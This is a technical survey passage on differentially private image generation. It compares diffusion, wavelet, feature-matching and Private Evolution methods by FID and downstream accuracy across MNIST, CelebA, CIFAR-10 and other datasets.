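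Adding fresh noise during sampling improved the FID at every ε and hardly changed the accuracy. Some of the improvement may come from the number of steps, since the stochastic samplers took 1,000 by default and the deterministic one took only 50.

The two Churn rows at ε = 0.2 come from the same trained model, with the same privacy guarantee, and differ only in their sampler settings. The settings tuned for FID raised the noise level by 20% at each step, although the schedule lowers it by only about 1%, so the sampler repeated much of the denoising. They also used strong guidance, which pushes each sample towards the typical look of the requested class. The settings tuned for accuracy raised the noise by 1% and used guidance one-eighth as strong.

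Dockhorn and colleagues think the first version gave up variety to get cleaner digits. FID rewards variety too, but here the cleaner strokes evidently affected the score more. A classifier needs examples of many ways of writing a 7, and its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points. At ε = 10, the choice lowered accuracy by less than one point, because a good denoiser leaves fewer mistakes to correct.

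DPDM's FID of 61.9 and accuracy of 86.3% at ε = 0.2 are both correct, but they come from different sets of images. The DPDM team also searched through dozens of sampler settings to find the two that produced these results, and the reported ε does not include the privacy loss from that tuning.

*Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) proposes a method that requires no training. Its denoiser is an average computed directly from the private images, with a limit on how much each can contribute, and the privacy guarantee comes from the sampling process. The guarantee covers only a set number of released images, whereas a model trained with DP-SGD can produce any number at the same ε.

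### Newer results without public data

DPDM's published scores date from 2022 and 2023. Gong and colleagues have since rerun it in their benchmark, with a network of 3.8 million weights and settings shared across methods. *From Easy to Hard++* adds the FIDs at ε = 1 and a new method, FETA-Pro, which also uses no public images. Like DP-FETA, FETA-Pro first trains a diffusion model on noisy average images. It then trains the model on images that a small helper network generates to match a noisy summary of the real images' textures and edges, and finally on the real images with DP-SGD.

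| FID | MNIST, ε = 1 | MNIST, ε = 10 | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 10 | CelebA, ε = 1 | CelebA, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPDM, as first published | 23.4 | 5.01 | – | 97.7 | 71.8 | 21.1 |
| DPDM, rerun | 36.1 | 4.4 | 206.4 | 110.1 | 153.9 | 28.8 |
| DP-GAN | 57.0 | 30.3 | 187.5 | 138.7 | 112.5 | 31.7 |
| DP-FETA | 13.7 | 3.4 | 139.8 | 95.3 | 60.2 | 24.8 |
| FETA-Pro | 8.0 | 2.5 | 120.4 | 69.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 |

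The rerun of DPDM did about as well as the original on MNIST at ε = 10, but much worse at ε = 1, especially on faces. One likely reason is that Dockhorn and colleagues tuned the sampler separately for each ε, and the choice of sampler matters more when the noise is strong. The larger network may also have hurt the results. The face models differed too, since the original didn't use labels, while the rerun generated men and women on request.

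At ε = 1, the GAN had a better FID than the rerun DPDM on both CIFAR-10 and CelebA, so training by regression doesn't by itself guarantee better images than adversarial training under strong noise. DP-FETA and FETA-Pro use the same kind of diffusion model as DPDM but beat the GAN in every comparison in the table. The difference seems to come from how much the model has learned before DP-SGD begins. FETA-Pro's digits at ε = 1 come close to what DPDM first achieved at ε = 10.

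Developers can get a bigger head start by fine-tuning a diffusion model already trained on public images, so scores from such models don't belong in this comparison. *StraightDP* (2026), for example, also reports results on MNIST, but its models first train on public images of handwritten Japanese characters.

### Where private denoisers still fail

Without public data, differentially private diffusion models cannot yet generate clear colour photographs of many different things. Dockhorn and colleagues trained DPDM on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet at 32×32 pixels, both at ε = 10. The samples had plausible colours and textures but no clear objects. FID was better on ImageNet (61.3) than on CIFAR-10 (97.7), although the model made fewer passes through ImageNet and used fewer noisy copies of each image. The team partly credits ImageNet's larger size. FETA-Pro improved the FID on CIFAR-10 to 69.0,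 but a classifier trained on its images still recognizes only 47.0% of real ones.

Very small ε is another weak point. In the benchmark's FashionMNIST tests at ε = 0.2, methods that add noise to a summary or to the training loss beat those that add it to gradients, with a best accuracy of 71.2%. DPDM's original figure for this setting is 72.3%, but it was measured with a different classifier and a sampler tuned for accuracy, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show which approach is better.

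Larger images are also harder to generate well. When Dockhorn and colleagues doubled the width and height of the CelebA faces to 64 pixels, the FID at ε = 10 rose from 21.1 to 78.3. They enlarged the network by only 11% and used eight noisy copies per image. The generated images were recognizable as faces but had distorted features.

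## Why fine detail is lost before overall shape

A common explanation for blurry private samples is that privacy noise hides the fine detail of the training images before it hides their overall shape. Most of the contrast in a photograph comes from low spatial frequencies, the gradual changes in brightness and colour that form large areas and outlines. Fine detail, such as hair and skin texture, is in the high frequencies and adds little contrast. If detail also makes up only a small part of each gradient, a fixed amount of noise should hide it first. Several methods rely on this argument, but nobody seems to have tested it directly, and some results don't fit it.

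### The argument on sixteen pixels

The Haar wavelet transform separates an image into a coarse version and the detail that the coarse version leaves out. For example, a patch of 4×4 pixels, with brightness measured from mid-grey, might have the values 9, 7, −7, −9 in its first and third rows and 7, 9, −9, −7 in its second and fourth. The left half is light and the right half is dark, with a faint checkerboard texture over both.

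One Haar step divides the patch into blocks of 2×2 pixels. For a block with a and b in its top row and c and d below them, it computes four coefficients:

- coarse brightness, (a + b + c + d)/2
- horizontal edges, (a + b − c − d)/2
- vertical edges, (a − b + c − d)/2
- diagonal texture, (a − b − c + d)/2

Each of the two left blocks gives the coefficients 16, 0, 0 and 2, and each of the two right blocks gives −16, 0, 0 and 2. The energy of a set of coefficients is the sum of their squares. The four coarse coefficients have an energy of 1,024 and the twelve detail coefficients have an energy of 16, so the coarse coefficients account for 98.5% of the total.

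We then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4 to all sixteen coefficients. The coarse values are four times that standard deviation in size, so the noise reverses the sign of any one of them only about once in 30,000 tries. It reverses the sign of a texture value 31% of the time, because those values are only half the standard deviation.

Turning the noisy coefficients straight back into pixels gives a grainy patch. To minimize squared error, a program would first multiply each coefficient by s²/(s² + n²), where s is the coefficient's usual size and n is the standard deviation of the noise. This factor is 0.94 for the coarse values, 0.2 for the texture and 0 for the edges. On average, the light area then keeps 7.5 of its original brightness of 8 and the boundary between light and dark remains, but the checkerboard texture shrinks from ±1 to ±0.2 and almost disappears.

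### From weak gradients to blur

Training with squared error has the same imbalance. A network that starts by predicting mid-grey everywhere is wrong by 16 on each coarse coefficient and by 2 on each texture coefficient. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so it is eight times as large for a coarse coefficient as for a texture coefficient.

When a network can't learn the fine detail, it minimizes its expected squared error by outputting a blurred average of the possible details. As with PSNR, a smear scores better than a crisp stroke in the wrong place. This is why a diffusion model with a poor denoiser tends towards smooth images. Squared error can't fully explain the blur, however, because the blurry digits of Xie and colleagues came from a GAN, and GANs don't train on squared error.

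The example also carries over only loosely from coefficients to gradients. DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients used to update the weights, and one weight usually affects both coarse and fine parts of the image. Clipping can also shorten strong and weak gradients to the same length. Once a network has learned the coarse structure, the remaining gradients come mostly from detail and can be as long after clipping as the earlier ones were. In that case, detail would be lost in the noise mainly because it differs from image to image, so its gradients cancel when added together. If so, detail that many images share should be easier to learn than detail found in only a few.

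### Evidence for and against

Bayrooti and colleagues state the argument clearly, but as a hypothesis. They expect gradients from coarse coefficients to stand out better against the noise, but they do not measure gradients at different frequencies.

Experiments on ordinary networks offer some indirect support. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) showed that networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. In one test on MNIST, the networks quickly fitted low-frequency noise, which hurt their performance on new data, and fitted high-frequency noise only later. Privacy noise changes a network's weights, and according to *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021), the 2018 paper also suggested that the rapidly varying parts of a learned function are the most sensitive to such changes.

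But "frequency" here describes how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes. *Spectral Bias in Practice* treats this as separate from the fineness of detail in a picture. A network could draw fine hair with a function that changes slowly.

A direct test would compare the power spectrum of real and generated images, which shows how much energy they have at each spatial frequency. *Explicit Use of Fourier Spectrum in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) uses such a measure:

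distance = | average spectrum of real images − average spectrum of generated images | / average spectrum of real images.

Dividing by the real images' spectrum keeps the strong low frequencies from hiding errors in the weak high ones. That study found high-frequency errors in GANs trained without privacy noise, especially on larger photographs. Testing the effect of DP-SGD would therefore require training the same generator with and without noise, and no such experiment seems to have been published.

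The evidence from private generators is mostly visual. Li, Gong and colleagues (2025) found in *From Easy to Hard* that DPDM's samples at ε = 1 were blurry, especially on FashionMNIST, and concluded that the model had learned only fairly coarse features. In contrast, the images that Dockhorn and colleagues generated after training on CIFAR-10 had plausible colours and textures but no clear objects. Objects in CIFAR-10 vary widely in shape and position, while patches of grass or sky look much alike, so this result is better explained by the idea that features shared across images survive than by the idea that coarse features do.

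Strong noise can also damage the coarsest features. In an experiment on bedroom photographs described below, a diffusion model trained with ordinary DP-SGD at ε = 0.5 produced images with severely distorted colours.

Several private training methods, including some with "spectral" in their names, try to remove noise from gradients without treating coarse and fine parts of an image differently. *Spectral-DP* (2023) adds the privacy noise after a Fourier transform and then filters it. DOPPLER, which *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) reviews, smooths the sequence of noisy gradients over the course of training.

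### Private shapes with public detail

If noise harms detail most, a developer could avoid learning detail from the private images at all. DP-Wavelet, the method of Bayrooti and colleagues, does this for pictures with captions. It starts from a public model that describes an image as a sequence of tokens, or codes, for its wavelet coefficients. The coarse tokens come first, and the model predicts each token from the caption and the earlier tokens. The method has two stages:

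1. Reduce each private image to its coarse coefficients, equivalent to a 32×32 picture, and fine-tune the model on their tokens with differential privacy.
2. Generate coarse tokens with the private model, and let the original public model fill in the rest.

The second stage never uses the private images, so the finished pictures keep the same ε by the post-processing property of differential privacy. The guarantee doesn't cover the captions, which the method treats as public.

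The team compared DP-Wavelet with two other models on MM-CelebA-HQ, a set of captioned celebrity faces, and the table gives their FIDs. DP-LDM adapts Stable Diffusion. DP-LlamaGen generates tokens row by row, so it produces structure and detail together.

| Training | DP-Wavelet | DP-LDM | DP-LlamaGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model only | 54.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 18.2 | 25.7 | 32.5 |
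| Fine-tuned at ε = 10 | 22.2 | 22.9 | 63.7 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 1 | 39.4 | 25.9 | 74.2 |

At ε = 10, DP-Wavelet lost little quality and was level with DP-LDM. At ε = 1, its FID was 39.4, more than twice its non-private value of 18.2, and DP-LDM did much better. The same public model added the detail in every case, so the increase must have started with errors in the coarse images, which suggests that the noise can damage coarse structure too.

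On MS-COCO, a collection of varied everyday photographs, DP-Wavelet had the worst FID of the three at both privacy settings, with 19.4 at ε = 10 and 20.1 at ε = 1, compared with 12.3 and 12.8 for DP-LDM. The team points out that Stable Diffusion's huge public training set already covers this kind of image, and DP-LDM scored 13.2 before any fine-tuning. They found that DP-Wavelet's coarse images captured much of the structure and colour, and attributed the remaining gap to the public model that adds the detail.

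The coarse stage looks less successful when measured by LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person. Here it compares each generated image with the real one that has the same caption. On MS-COCO, fine-tuning without privacy improved DP-Wavelet's score from 0.751 to 0.666. With privacy, the score was 0.751 at ε = 10 and 0.749 at ε = 1, so by this measure the model gained almost nothing from the private photographs.

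These comparisons don't isolate the effect of leaving out the detail, because the models also differ in size and training. DP-LlamaGen has more than twice as many trainable weights as DP-Wavelet and took 1,125 private training steps, compared with 100,000 for DP-Wavelet. The comparisons lack a control in which DP-Wavelet's own model is trained privately on all of its tokens.

### Learning from noisy averages first

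DP-FETA needs no public images, because its diffusion model first trains on noisy averages of the private ones.

To make one average, which Li and colleagues call a central image, the program draws a random batch from one class, clips each image to a maximum length C, averages them and adds noise. With B for the expected batch size, x for an image as a list of pixel values, and z for standard normal noise,

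central image = (1/B) · ( Σ x·min(1, C/‖x‖) + σC·z ).

A central image is made in the same way as the noisy gradient in DP-SGD, but with pixels in place of weights. A 28×28 digit has 784 pixels, whereas the diffusion models in the benchmark have 3.8 million weights. The limit on the signal-to-noise ratio is B/(σ√d), where d is the number of pixels or weights, so at the same B and σ it is about 70 times higher for a central image than for a gradient. Averaging removes most fine detail even without noise, because strokes and hairs fall in different places in different images.

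The post-processing rule allows the model to train on the central images for any length of time. The model easily memorizes such a small set, so the program applies a random series of standard alterations to each image. These alterations lowered the FID by an average of 12.4% at ε = 1.

Making more central images leaves less of the privacy budget for DP-SGD, which then needs a larger σ. The next table shows this trade-off at ε = 1.

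| Central images | σ, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | σ, CelebA | Accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.8 | 94.1% | 5.9 | 81.9% |
| 50 | 13.2 | 96.5% | 6.0 | 84.0% |
| 500 | 16.1 | 96.1% | 6.8 | 86.5% |
| 1,250 | 40.0 | 93.3% | 9.2 | 81.2% |

Fifty averages were enough for the digits, but the more varied faces needed about 500. Beyond that, the extra noise in DP-SGD outweighed the benefit of the better start. On average, models with a warm-up needed 18% as many DP-SGD steps to reach the final FID of a model without one.

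At ε = 1, DP-FETA lowered DPDM's FID from 23.4 to 8.5 on MNIST and from 77.1 to 41.5 on CelebA, but only from 57.1 to 52.8 on Camelyon's tissue images. The central images of tissue were pink, like the originals, but showed no cell structure, so the model could learn little from them beyond colour. This fits the argument, although the size of the gain depends on the baseline. In the team's later experiments, DPDM's FID on Camelyon at ε = 1 was far higher, and DP-FETA halved it.

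Learning coarse features first can also reduce image quality. When the team added training on central images between public pretraining and DP-SGD, the model's FID on Camelyon worsened from 39.1 to 46.2. They suggest that the central images shifted the model towards coarse features at the expense of fine ones.

### Adding a summary of texture

Central images work best when many pictures look alike. FETA-Pro therefore adds an intermediate stage that uses what Gong and colleagues call frequency features. For an image x and a list w of random numbers, one for each pixel, the program computes cos(w·x) and sin(w·x). It does this for 5,000 random lists, averages each of the 10,000 results over the images in each class, and adds noise.

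Each random Fourier feature uses a random w, and w·x combines all the pixels of an image x into a single number. The averages of these features describe how a whole collection of images is distributed. Despite their name, the features do not separate coarse detail from fine, as an ordinary Fourier transform does by comparing an image with regular waves of different widths.

Even so, these features seem to preserve more detail than central images do. FETA-Pro's helper network generates images from the features, and the team scored those images for texture complexity, which reflects the number of edges and the irregularity of patterns. On CIFAR-10, images based on these features scored 1.56, compared with 1.23 for images based on central images and 2.17 for the real photographs. Grain might also raise this score, so the score isn't a pure measure of useful detail.

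The helper is a GAN's generator without a discriminator, and it produces 60,000 images to train the diffusion model. Without the helper, the diffusion model matched the features directly, and its FID on CelebA worsened from 48.0 to 260.1.

The team also tested each kind of warm-up separately, again at ε = 1:

| FID by warm-up | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CelebA | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPDM) | 36.1 | 28.8 or 53.5 | 153.9 | 111.9 |
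| Central images | 13.7 | 31.4 | 60.2 | 52.8 |
| Frequency features | 9.8 | 31.1 | 58.0 | 45.2 |
| Central images, then frequency features | 8.0 | 27.8 | 48.0 | 31.0 |

Using both warm-ups worked best, and their order mattered. On Camelyon, starting with the frequency features gave a worse FID, 37.7 instead of 31.0. The benefit on FashionMNIST is uncertain because the paper reports two FIDs for DPDM, 28.8 in its main results and 53.5 in its discussion of the warm-up. If 28.8 is correct, FETA-Pro improved the FID by only one point, and either warm-up alone made it worse.

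The team also recommends giving the least privacy budget to central images, more to frequency features and the most to DP-SGD, the last stage. When they gave too much to the two summaries, DP-SGD needed a σ of 152 instead of 15, and accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.3% to 93.5%.

Finally, they trained FETA-Pro without noise, which shows how much of the remaining loss is due to privacy:

| Dataset | FID, ε = 10 | FID, no noise | Accuracy, ε = 10 | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, real images |
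|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.5 | 1.1 | 98.6% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 11.6 | 5.7 | 88.1% | 91.0% | 94.5% |
| CelebA | 20.0 | 7.0 | 95.2% | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Camelyon | 20.3 | 6.6 | 84.3% | 86.3% | 87.7% |

On CelebA, noise nearly tripled the FID but hardly changed how well a classifier learned to tell men from women. This would be expected if the noise mostly removed fine detail, which matters little for this task. Missing variety could have the same effect, though, and FETA-Pro's reported recall on CelebA is low at ε = 1.

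These guarantees cover single images rather than people, as Gong (2026) stresses in *Towards High Quality DP Image Synthesis*, and CelebA has about 20 photographs per person.

### Treating a blurred copy as public

DP-Wavelet learns coarse structure privately and gets the detail from elsewhere. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that a blurred copy of every training image is already public and protects only the detail that blurring removed.

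Feature differential privacy uses the same inequality as ordinary DP but applies it to fewer pairs of datasets. In its simplest form, two datasets count as neighbours only if they differ in one image and both versions of that image have the same blurred copy. The guarantee therefore allows the model to reveal anything visible in the blurred copies.

Training begins on the blurred images without noise. The next stage can be ordinary DP-SGD on the sharp images. The team also developed an alternative that splits the loss into a part computed from the blurred image and a remainder. Only the gradient of the remainder needs clipping and noise. The two parts must use separately drawn batches, or the public part could reveal which images were in the private batch.

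The team trained networks with 32.8 million weights on three million bedroom photographs from the LSUN collection. A model trained without privacy had an FID of 26.5, and one trained only on blurred copies had an FID of 264.2. Starting from the model trained on blurred copies, DP-SGD reached 42.4 at ε = 0.5 and the alternative reached 43.2, and the generated bedrooms were sharp. Ordinary DP-SGD from scratch, with the same σ of 15.6, produced the distorted colours mentioned earlier.

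Strong noise does not always remove fine detail. By the single-step formula, the noise in each DP-SGD step was at least five times as large as the signal, yet the model learned such detail. The noise could average out over the batches of 16,384 images and roughly 90,000 steps, and bedroom images share many textures and edges, which should help their gradients add up.

The results were much weaker on AFHQ, a far smaller collection of animal faces, with batches of only 128 images. At ε = 8, DP-SGD from the blurred start had an FID of 115.5 and the alternative had 101.9. The FID was 25.2 without privacy and 149.1 for blurred copies alone. The faces were recognizable but looked pixelated. The team also filtered out the alternative's blurry samples, which helped its results. Ordinary DP-SGD scored 286.7 and produced nothing resembling an animal.

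### When the detail or the outline is sensitive

An ε of 0.5 gives a much weaker guarantee under feature DP than under ordinary DP. The feature DP guarantee limits how well an attacker who already has the blurred copy can reconstruct the rest of the image. If the attacker would succeed with probability p from the blurred copy alone, access to the model raises that probability to at most e^ε·p + δ. At ε = 0.5, the factor e^ε is about 1.65, which is a strong limit, but at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000.

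The guarantee doesn't limit an attacker's ability to tell whether someone's photograph was in the training set, because the blurred copy may reveal this. The copy may also identify the person, since blurring alone provides no formal privacy guarantee. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not recommend using the public features from their experiments in practice.

DP-Wavelet has no such gap in its guarantee, because it uses ordinary DP and never learns the private detail. Its weakness is that a public model invents the detail in its images. That may be harmless for skin texture in a portrait, but Camelyon labels a tissue image by whether it contains any tumour cells, which can depend on a few pixels. By filling in plausible cells, the public model could add or remove the tumour cells a doctor is looking for. Bayrooti and colleagues name medical imaging as a possible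 use of their method, but they tested it only on everyday photographs and celebrity faces.

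## Adding noise to summaries or votes instead of gradients

DP-SGD reuses the private images at every training step, and each use weakens the privacy guarantee. Two other approaches avoid this. A developer can measure the private collection once, add noise to the measurements and train a generator to match them, or leave an existing generator unchanged and use the private images to vote on its output. Methods based on noisy measurements work well at very small ε, but most gain little from a larger one. Voting can produce sharp photographs even at ε below 1, provided that the existing generator can already produce similar images.

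### One noisy average

*DP-MERF* (Harder, Adamczewski and Park, 2020) summarizes a collection of images with the random Fourier features that FETA-Pro later used in its warm-up. For each image x, it computes a cosine and a sine for each of D/2 random lists, then multiplies these D features by √(2/D) to form the feature vector φ(x). It averages these vectors over all m private images to get μ and adds Gaussian noise to μ once. It then trains a generator until the average feature vector of the generated images is close to the noisy μ.

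The feature vectors need no clipping because each has a length of exactly 1. Since cos² + sin² = 1, each of the D/2 pairs contributes 2/D to the squared length of φ(x). Replacing one image removes a vector of length 1/m from the average and adds another, which moves μ by at most 2/m. Noise with standard deviation 2σ/m on each entry therefore hides the change. Gong and colleagues prove that the limit is also 2/m when an image is added or removed, because this slightly changes the weight of every other image in the average.

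With μ̃ for the noisy average, G for the generator and z for its random input, the training loss is

‖ μ̃ − average of φ(G(z)) ‖².

Only μ̃ depends on the private images, so by the post-processing rule, the generator can train for any number of steps with no further privacy loss. It can also use any architecture, including one with batch normalization, which DP-SGD rules out because it mixes information between the images in a batch.

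The loss approximates the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two collections of images based on the similarity of every pair. Computing the MMD exactly would require comparing generated images with private ones at every step and adding noise each time. Random features replace each pairwise similarity with the product φ(x)·φ(y), which separates the private part of the calculation from the rest.

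To generate images by class, DP-MERF keeps a separate total for each class and still divides by m. The limit stays at 2/m, but there are more entries to add noise to.

### How much noise the average needs

The next table applies these formulas to the 60,000 MNIST digits, with D = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵. These are calculations, not results from the paper. The third column compares the maximum length of one class's total, 0.1, with the length of the noise added to it.

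| ε | σ | Largest signal-to-noise ratio for one class | Error bound, privacy noise | Error bound, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.3 | 1.8 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 8.0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.007 | 0.20 |

For a single step of DPDM on the same digits, the ratio was at most 0.04, 0.17 and 1.2. DP-MERF's real advantage is smaller than a comparison of the ratios suggests, because DP-SGD draws fresh noise at each step and some of it averages out, whereas the error in μ̃ stays the same throughout training.

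The last two columns come from a bound that Harder and colleagues prove for the version without labels. For large D, the expected error in the squared MMD is at most about

4Dσ²/m² + 8σ√D/m + 8√(2π/D).

The first two terms come from the privacy noise and grow with the number of random features, D. The last term comes from using a limited number of features and shrinks as D grows. Raising ε from 1 to 10 lowers the bound only from 0.25 to 0.21, because most of it then comes from the last term, which is unrelated to privacy.

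In the DP-MERF team's own tests, the method's digits at ε = 0.2 were more useful for training classifiers than digits from private GANs with ε values of up to 9.6. Those GANs were trained early on, before researchers knew how to rebalance the generator and the discriminator under noise.

### Other summaries

Later methods mostly change which features go into the average. Liew, Takahashi and Ueno (2021), in *PEARL*, release the collection's characteristic function, the average of e^{i t·x} for a set of random lists t. Its real and imaginary parts are averages of cosines and sines, so this is nearly the same summary as DP-MERF's. PEARL differs in two ways:

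- It spends half of the privacy budget on a noisy estimate of the average distance between images, which it uses to choose a suitable scale for t.
- While the generator trains, a critic gives more weight to the values of t at which real and generated images differ most. The critic sees only the noisy summary, so it uses no more of the budget.

The critic helped only slightly, improving FID on MNIST at ε = 1 from 3.79 to 3.52. The team computed these scores with features from LeNet, a small digit classifier, so they can't be compared with ordinary FIDs. Letting the critic set each weight freely didn't help, perhaps because it then concentrated on values of t where the summary was mostly noise.

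DP-NTK, from *Differentially Private Neural Tangent Kernels for Privacy-Preserving Data Generation* (2023), describes each image by the gradient of a neural network's output with respect to its weights. It still adds noise to an average of these descriptions, not to training steps. *Hermite Polynomial Features for Private Data Generation* (2021) replaces the random features with polynomials, aiming for an equally good approximation with fewer numbers. *Pre-trained Perceptual Features Improve Differentially Private Image Generation* (2022) presents DP-MEPF, which takes its features from networks trained on public images.

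DP-Kernel adds noise to the MMD loss, which avoids the error from random features. A second reason for the change, according to Gong and colleagues, is that matching a single average over all the data can cause mode collapse. Their results don't show that DP-Kernel solves this problem. At ε = 10, its recall was at most 0.02 on all seven datasets, compared with at most 0.03 for DP-MERF.

### Why a larger ε helps so little

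The DPDM team trained PEARL for comparison and measured an FID on MNIST of 133 at ε = 0.2, 121 at ε = 1 and 116 at ε = 10. This fiftyfold increase in ε improved PEARL's FID by only 13%, while DPDM's FID fell from 61.9 to 5.01. The accuracy of a convolutional network trained on PEARL's digits rose from 77.6% to 78.8%. On FashionMNIST, PEARL's FID improved from 160 at ε = 0.2 to 109 at ε = 1, but only to 102 at ε = 10.

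Liew and colleagues also saw little change in their samples until ε fell to 0.2, when the images became visibly worse. They explain that the noise is small because it is inversely proportional to the number of images. They give two reasons why PEARL produces worse images than an ordinary GAN even without privacy noise, neither of which a larger ε can fix. Reducing the images to a short summary loses information, and PEARL has no discriminator to check whole images for faults.

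Unlike DP-MERF and DP-Kernel, DP-NTK is sensitive to ε even though it adds noise to a summary. In the benchmark by Gong and colleagues, its accuracy on MNIST rose from 50.0% at ε = 1 to 91.3% at ε = 10, while DP-MERF's rose only from 80.3% to 81.3% and DP-Kernel's stayed close to 94%.

Summary methods can require much less computation. PEARL took less than ten minutes to train on MNIST with one graphics processor, compared with about a day on eight for DPDM.

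### Where gradient methods overtake them

Gong and colleagues compared methods on FashionMNIST with ε from 0.2 to 20. DP-Kernel and DP-MERF had the highest downstream accuracy at ε = 0.2. The table compares them with other methods as ε grows.

| Method | Where the noise goes | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-Kernel | Training loss | 71.2% | 68.4% | 70.0% |
| DP-MERF | Average features | 70.6% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
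| DP-NTK | Average features | below 70.6% | 64.4% | 76.3% |
| DP-LoRA | Gradients | below 70.6% | 63.5% | 83.8% |
| DPDM | Gradients | below 70.6% | 76.4% | 85.6% |
| DP-FETA | Average images and gradients | below 70.6% | 81.7% | 87.3% |

DPDM and DP-FETA overtook the two leaders somewhere between ε = 0.2 and ε = 1, and there are no results in between to show where. DP-LoRA was still behind DP-Kernel at ε = 1 but well ahead at ε = 10. The gradient methods generally kept their lead at ε = 20.

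The ranking at ε = 0.2 is uncertain. DP-MERF scored eight points higher at ε = 0.2 than at ε = 1, despite the greater noise, so differences of several points may be due to chance. Tuning DPDM's sampler for this ε, as its developers did, could also change the ε at which the ranking reverses.

Accuracy also overstates the image quality of the summary methods. At ε = 10, the FID for clothing images (lower is better) was 74.2 for DP-Kernel and 106.4 for DP-MERF, compared with 17.1 for DPDM.

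### Private Evolution

Lin, Gopi and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*, don't train a generator at all. Their method, Private Evolution, needs an existing model that can do two things: generate random images and produce variations of a given image. It works in rounds:

1. The model generates a first set of candidate images.
2. Each private image votes for the candidate most similar to it, as measured by the features of a network such as Inception.
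3. The program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every candidate's vote count and sets counts below a threshold to zero.
4. It draws candidates at random, favouring those with high noisy counts.
5. The model produces variations of the chosen candidates, and these compete in the next round.

To prepare for the last step, the program can compare each private image with the average features of several variations of a candidate, instead of with the candidate's own features. This favours candidates whose variations will also match well.

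Each private image has one vote, so adding or removing it changes one count by 1. Every image votes in every round, and T rounds with noise σ give the same privacy guarantee as a single round with noise σ/√T. Running four times as many rounds at the same ε therefore requires twice as much noise in each round. The required noise doesn't depend on the number of weights in the model or pixels in the images. For labelled data, the program runs a separate vote for each class, which doesn't weaken the guarantee because each image votes only in its own class.

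The private images never enter the generator, and the privacy guarantee covers the candidates from every round. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a developer can therefore use a commercial model without trusting the company that runs it. But the guarantee covers only the use of the private images in voting, so if the same images were also in the model's original training set, the model could still reproduce them.

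### Noise in the vote

Suppose 4,500 private images vote among 4,500 candidates, and the method runs for eight rounds at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The method must then add noise with a standard deviation of about 10.6 to each count, but the average candidate gets only one vote. Unless some candidates attract dozens of votes, the noise largely determines which ones win. With 100 candidates, the average rises to 45 votes, and the candidates with the most real votes are much easier to identify. The threshold also helps by removing many candidates whose counts are only noise.

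Stronger noise causes the method to select the wrong images but does not blur them. The generator's weights contain no added noise, so badly chosen images are as sharp as good ones. With enough noise, selection becomes almost random. In the benchmark, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75.3% at ε = 10 to 64.6% at ε = 1. Making variations of variations might also degrade the images for reasons unrelated to privacy, but Lin and colleagues leave that question open.

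### Strong on photographs, weak on digits

Private Evolution had the best FID of the twelve methods in the benchmark on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, scoring 9.2. PrivImage was next at 13.1. Lin and colleagues, who developed Private Evolution, reached 7.87 at ε = 0.67 in their own tests. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues needed ε = 32 for a similar score with a model they pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the private images. DP-MEPF couldn't reach a similar score even without privacy noise, which is further evidence that summaries limit quality.

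The benchmark comparison favours Private Evolution in generator size, since its ImageNet generator had about 270 million weights and most of the others had 3.8 million. In tests by Lin and colleagues, Private Evolution still beat the competing methods with a generator of 100 million weights, though it took more rounds to reach good results. Private Evolution's CIFAR-10 images had the best FID but weren't the best training data. A classifier trained on PrivImage's images reached 78.4% accuracy, three points more than one trained on Private Evolution's.

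On MNIST, Private Evolution's FID was 45.3, about ten times DPDM's 4.4, even though DPDM used no public images. A generator trained on ImageNet's photographs rarely produces anything like a handwritten digit, and voting can only select from the images it produces. The choice of public images also matters when the private images are photographs. Accuracy was 67.7% when Gong and colleagues trained the generator on the 5% of ImageNet's categories closest to CIFAR-10, but 37.9% when they used a random 10% of ImageNet.

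Lin and colleagues argue that repeated selection can still change a generator's output substantially, because a good model can produce almost any image with some small probability. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the output converges to the private collection, and they show samples that look more like Camelyon's tissue images with each round. A classifier trained on the results reached 80.3% at ε = 10, compared with 91.1% for the fine-tuned model of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues and 50% for guessing. In the benchmark, which used a fifth as many generated images and different settings, Private Evolution reached 64.9%. Lin and colleagues consider training more promising when private images are plentiful and no similar public model exists.

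The method can also work with very small collections. Lin and colleagues used Stable Diffusion with two sets of 100 photographs at 512×512 pixels, each set showing a different cat owned by an author. They report that the generated images captured each cat's main characteristics, but support this with sample images rather than scores.

Private Evolution returns a set of images instead of a private model, but its user can use the generator to make more variations of those images without further privacy loss. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of images from 50,000 to a million raised the accuracy of an ensemble of five classifiers from 84.8% to 89.1%.

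### Voting on captions and simulated images

*Synthesize Privacy-Preserving High-Resolution Images via Private Textual Intermediaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the vote to text. In its method, SPTI, a language model writes candidate captions and an image generator draws a picture from each. Each private image votes for the caption whose picture it most resembles. SPTI adds noise to the vote counts, and the language model then writes variations of the winning captions. The image generator draws the final captions and supplies all the fine detail, so a wrongly chosen caption still produces a clear picture, but of the wrong scene.

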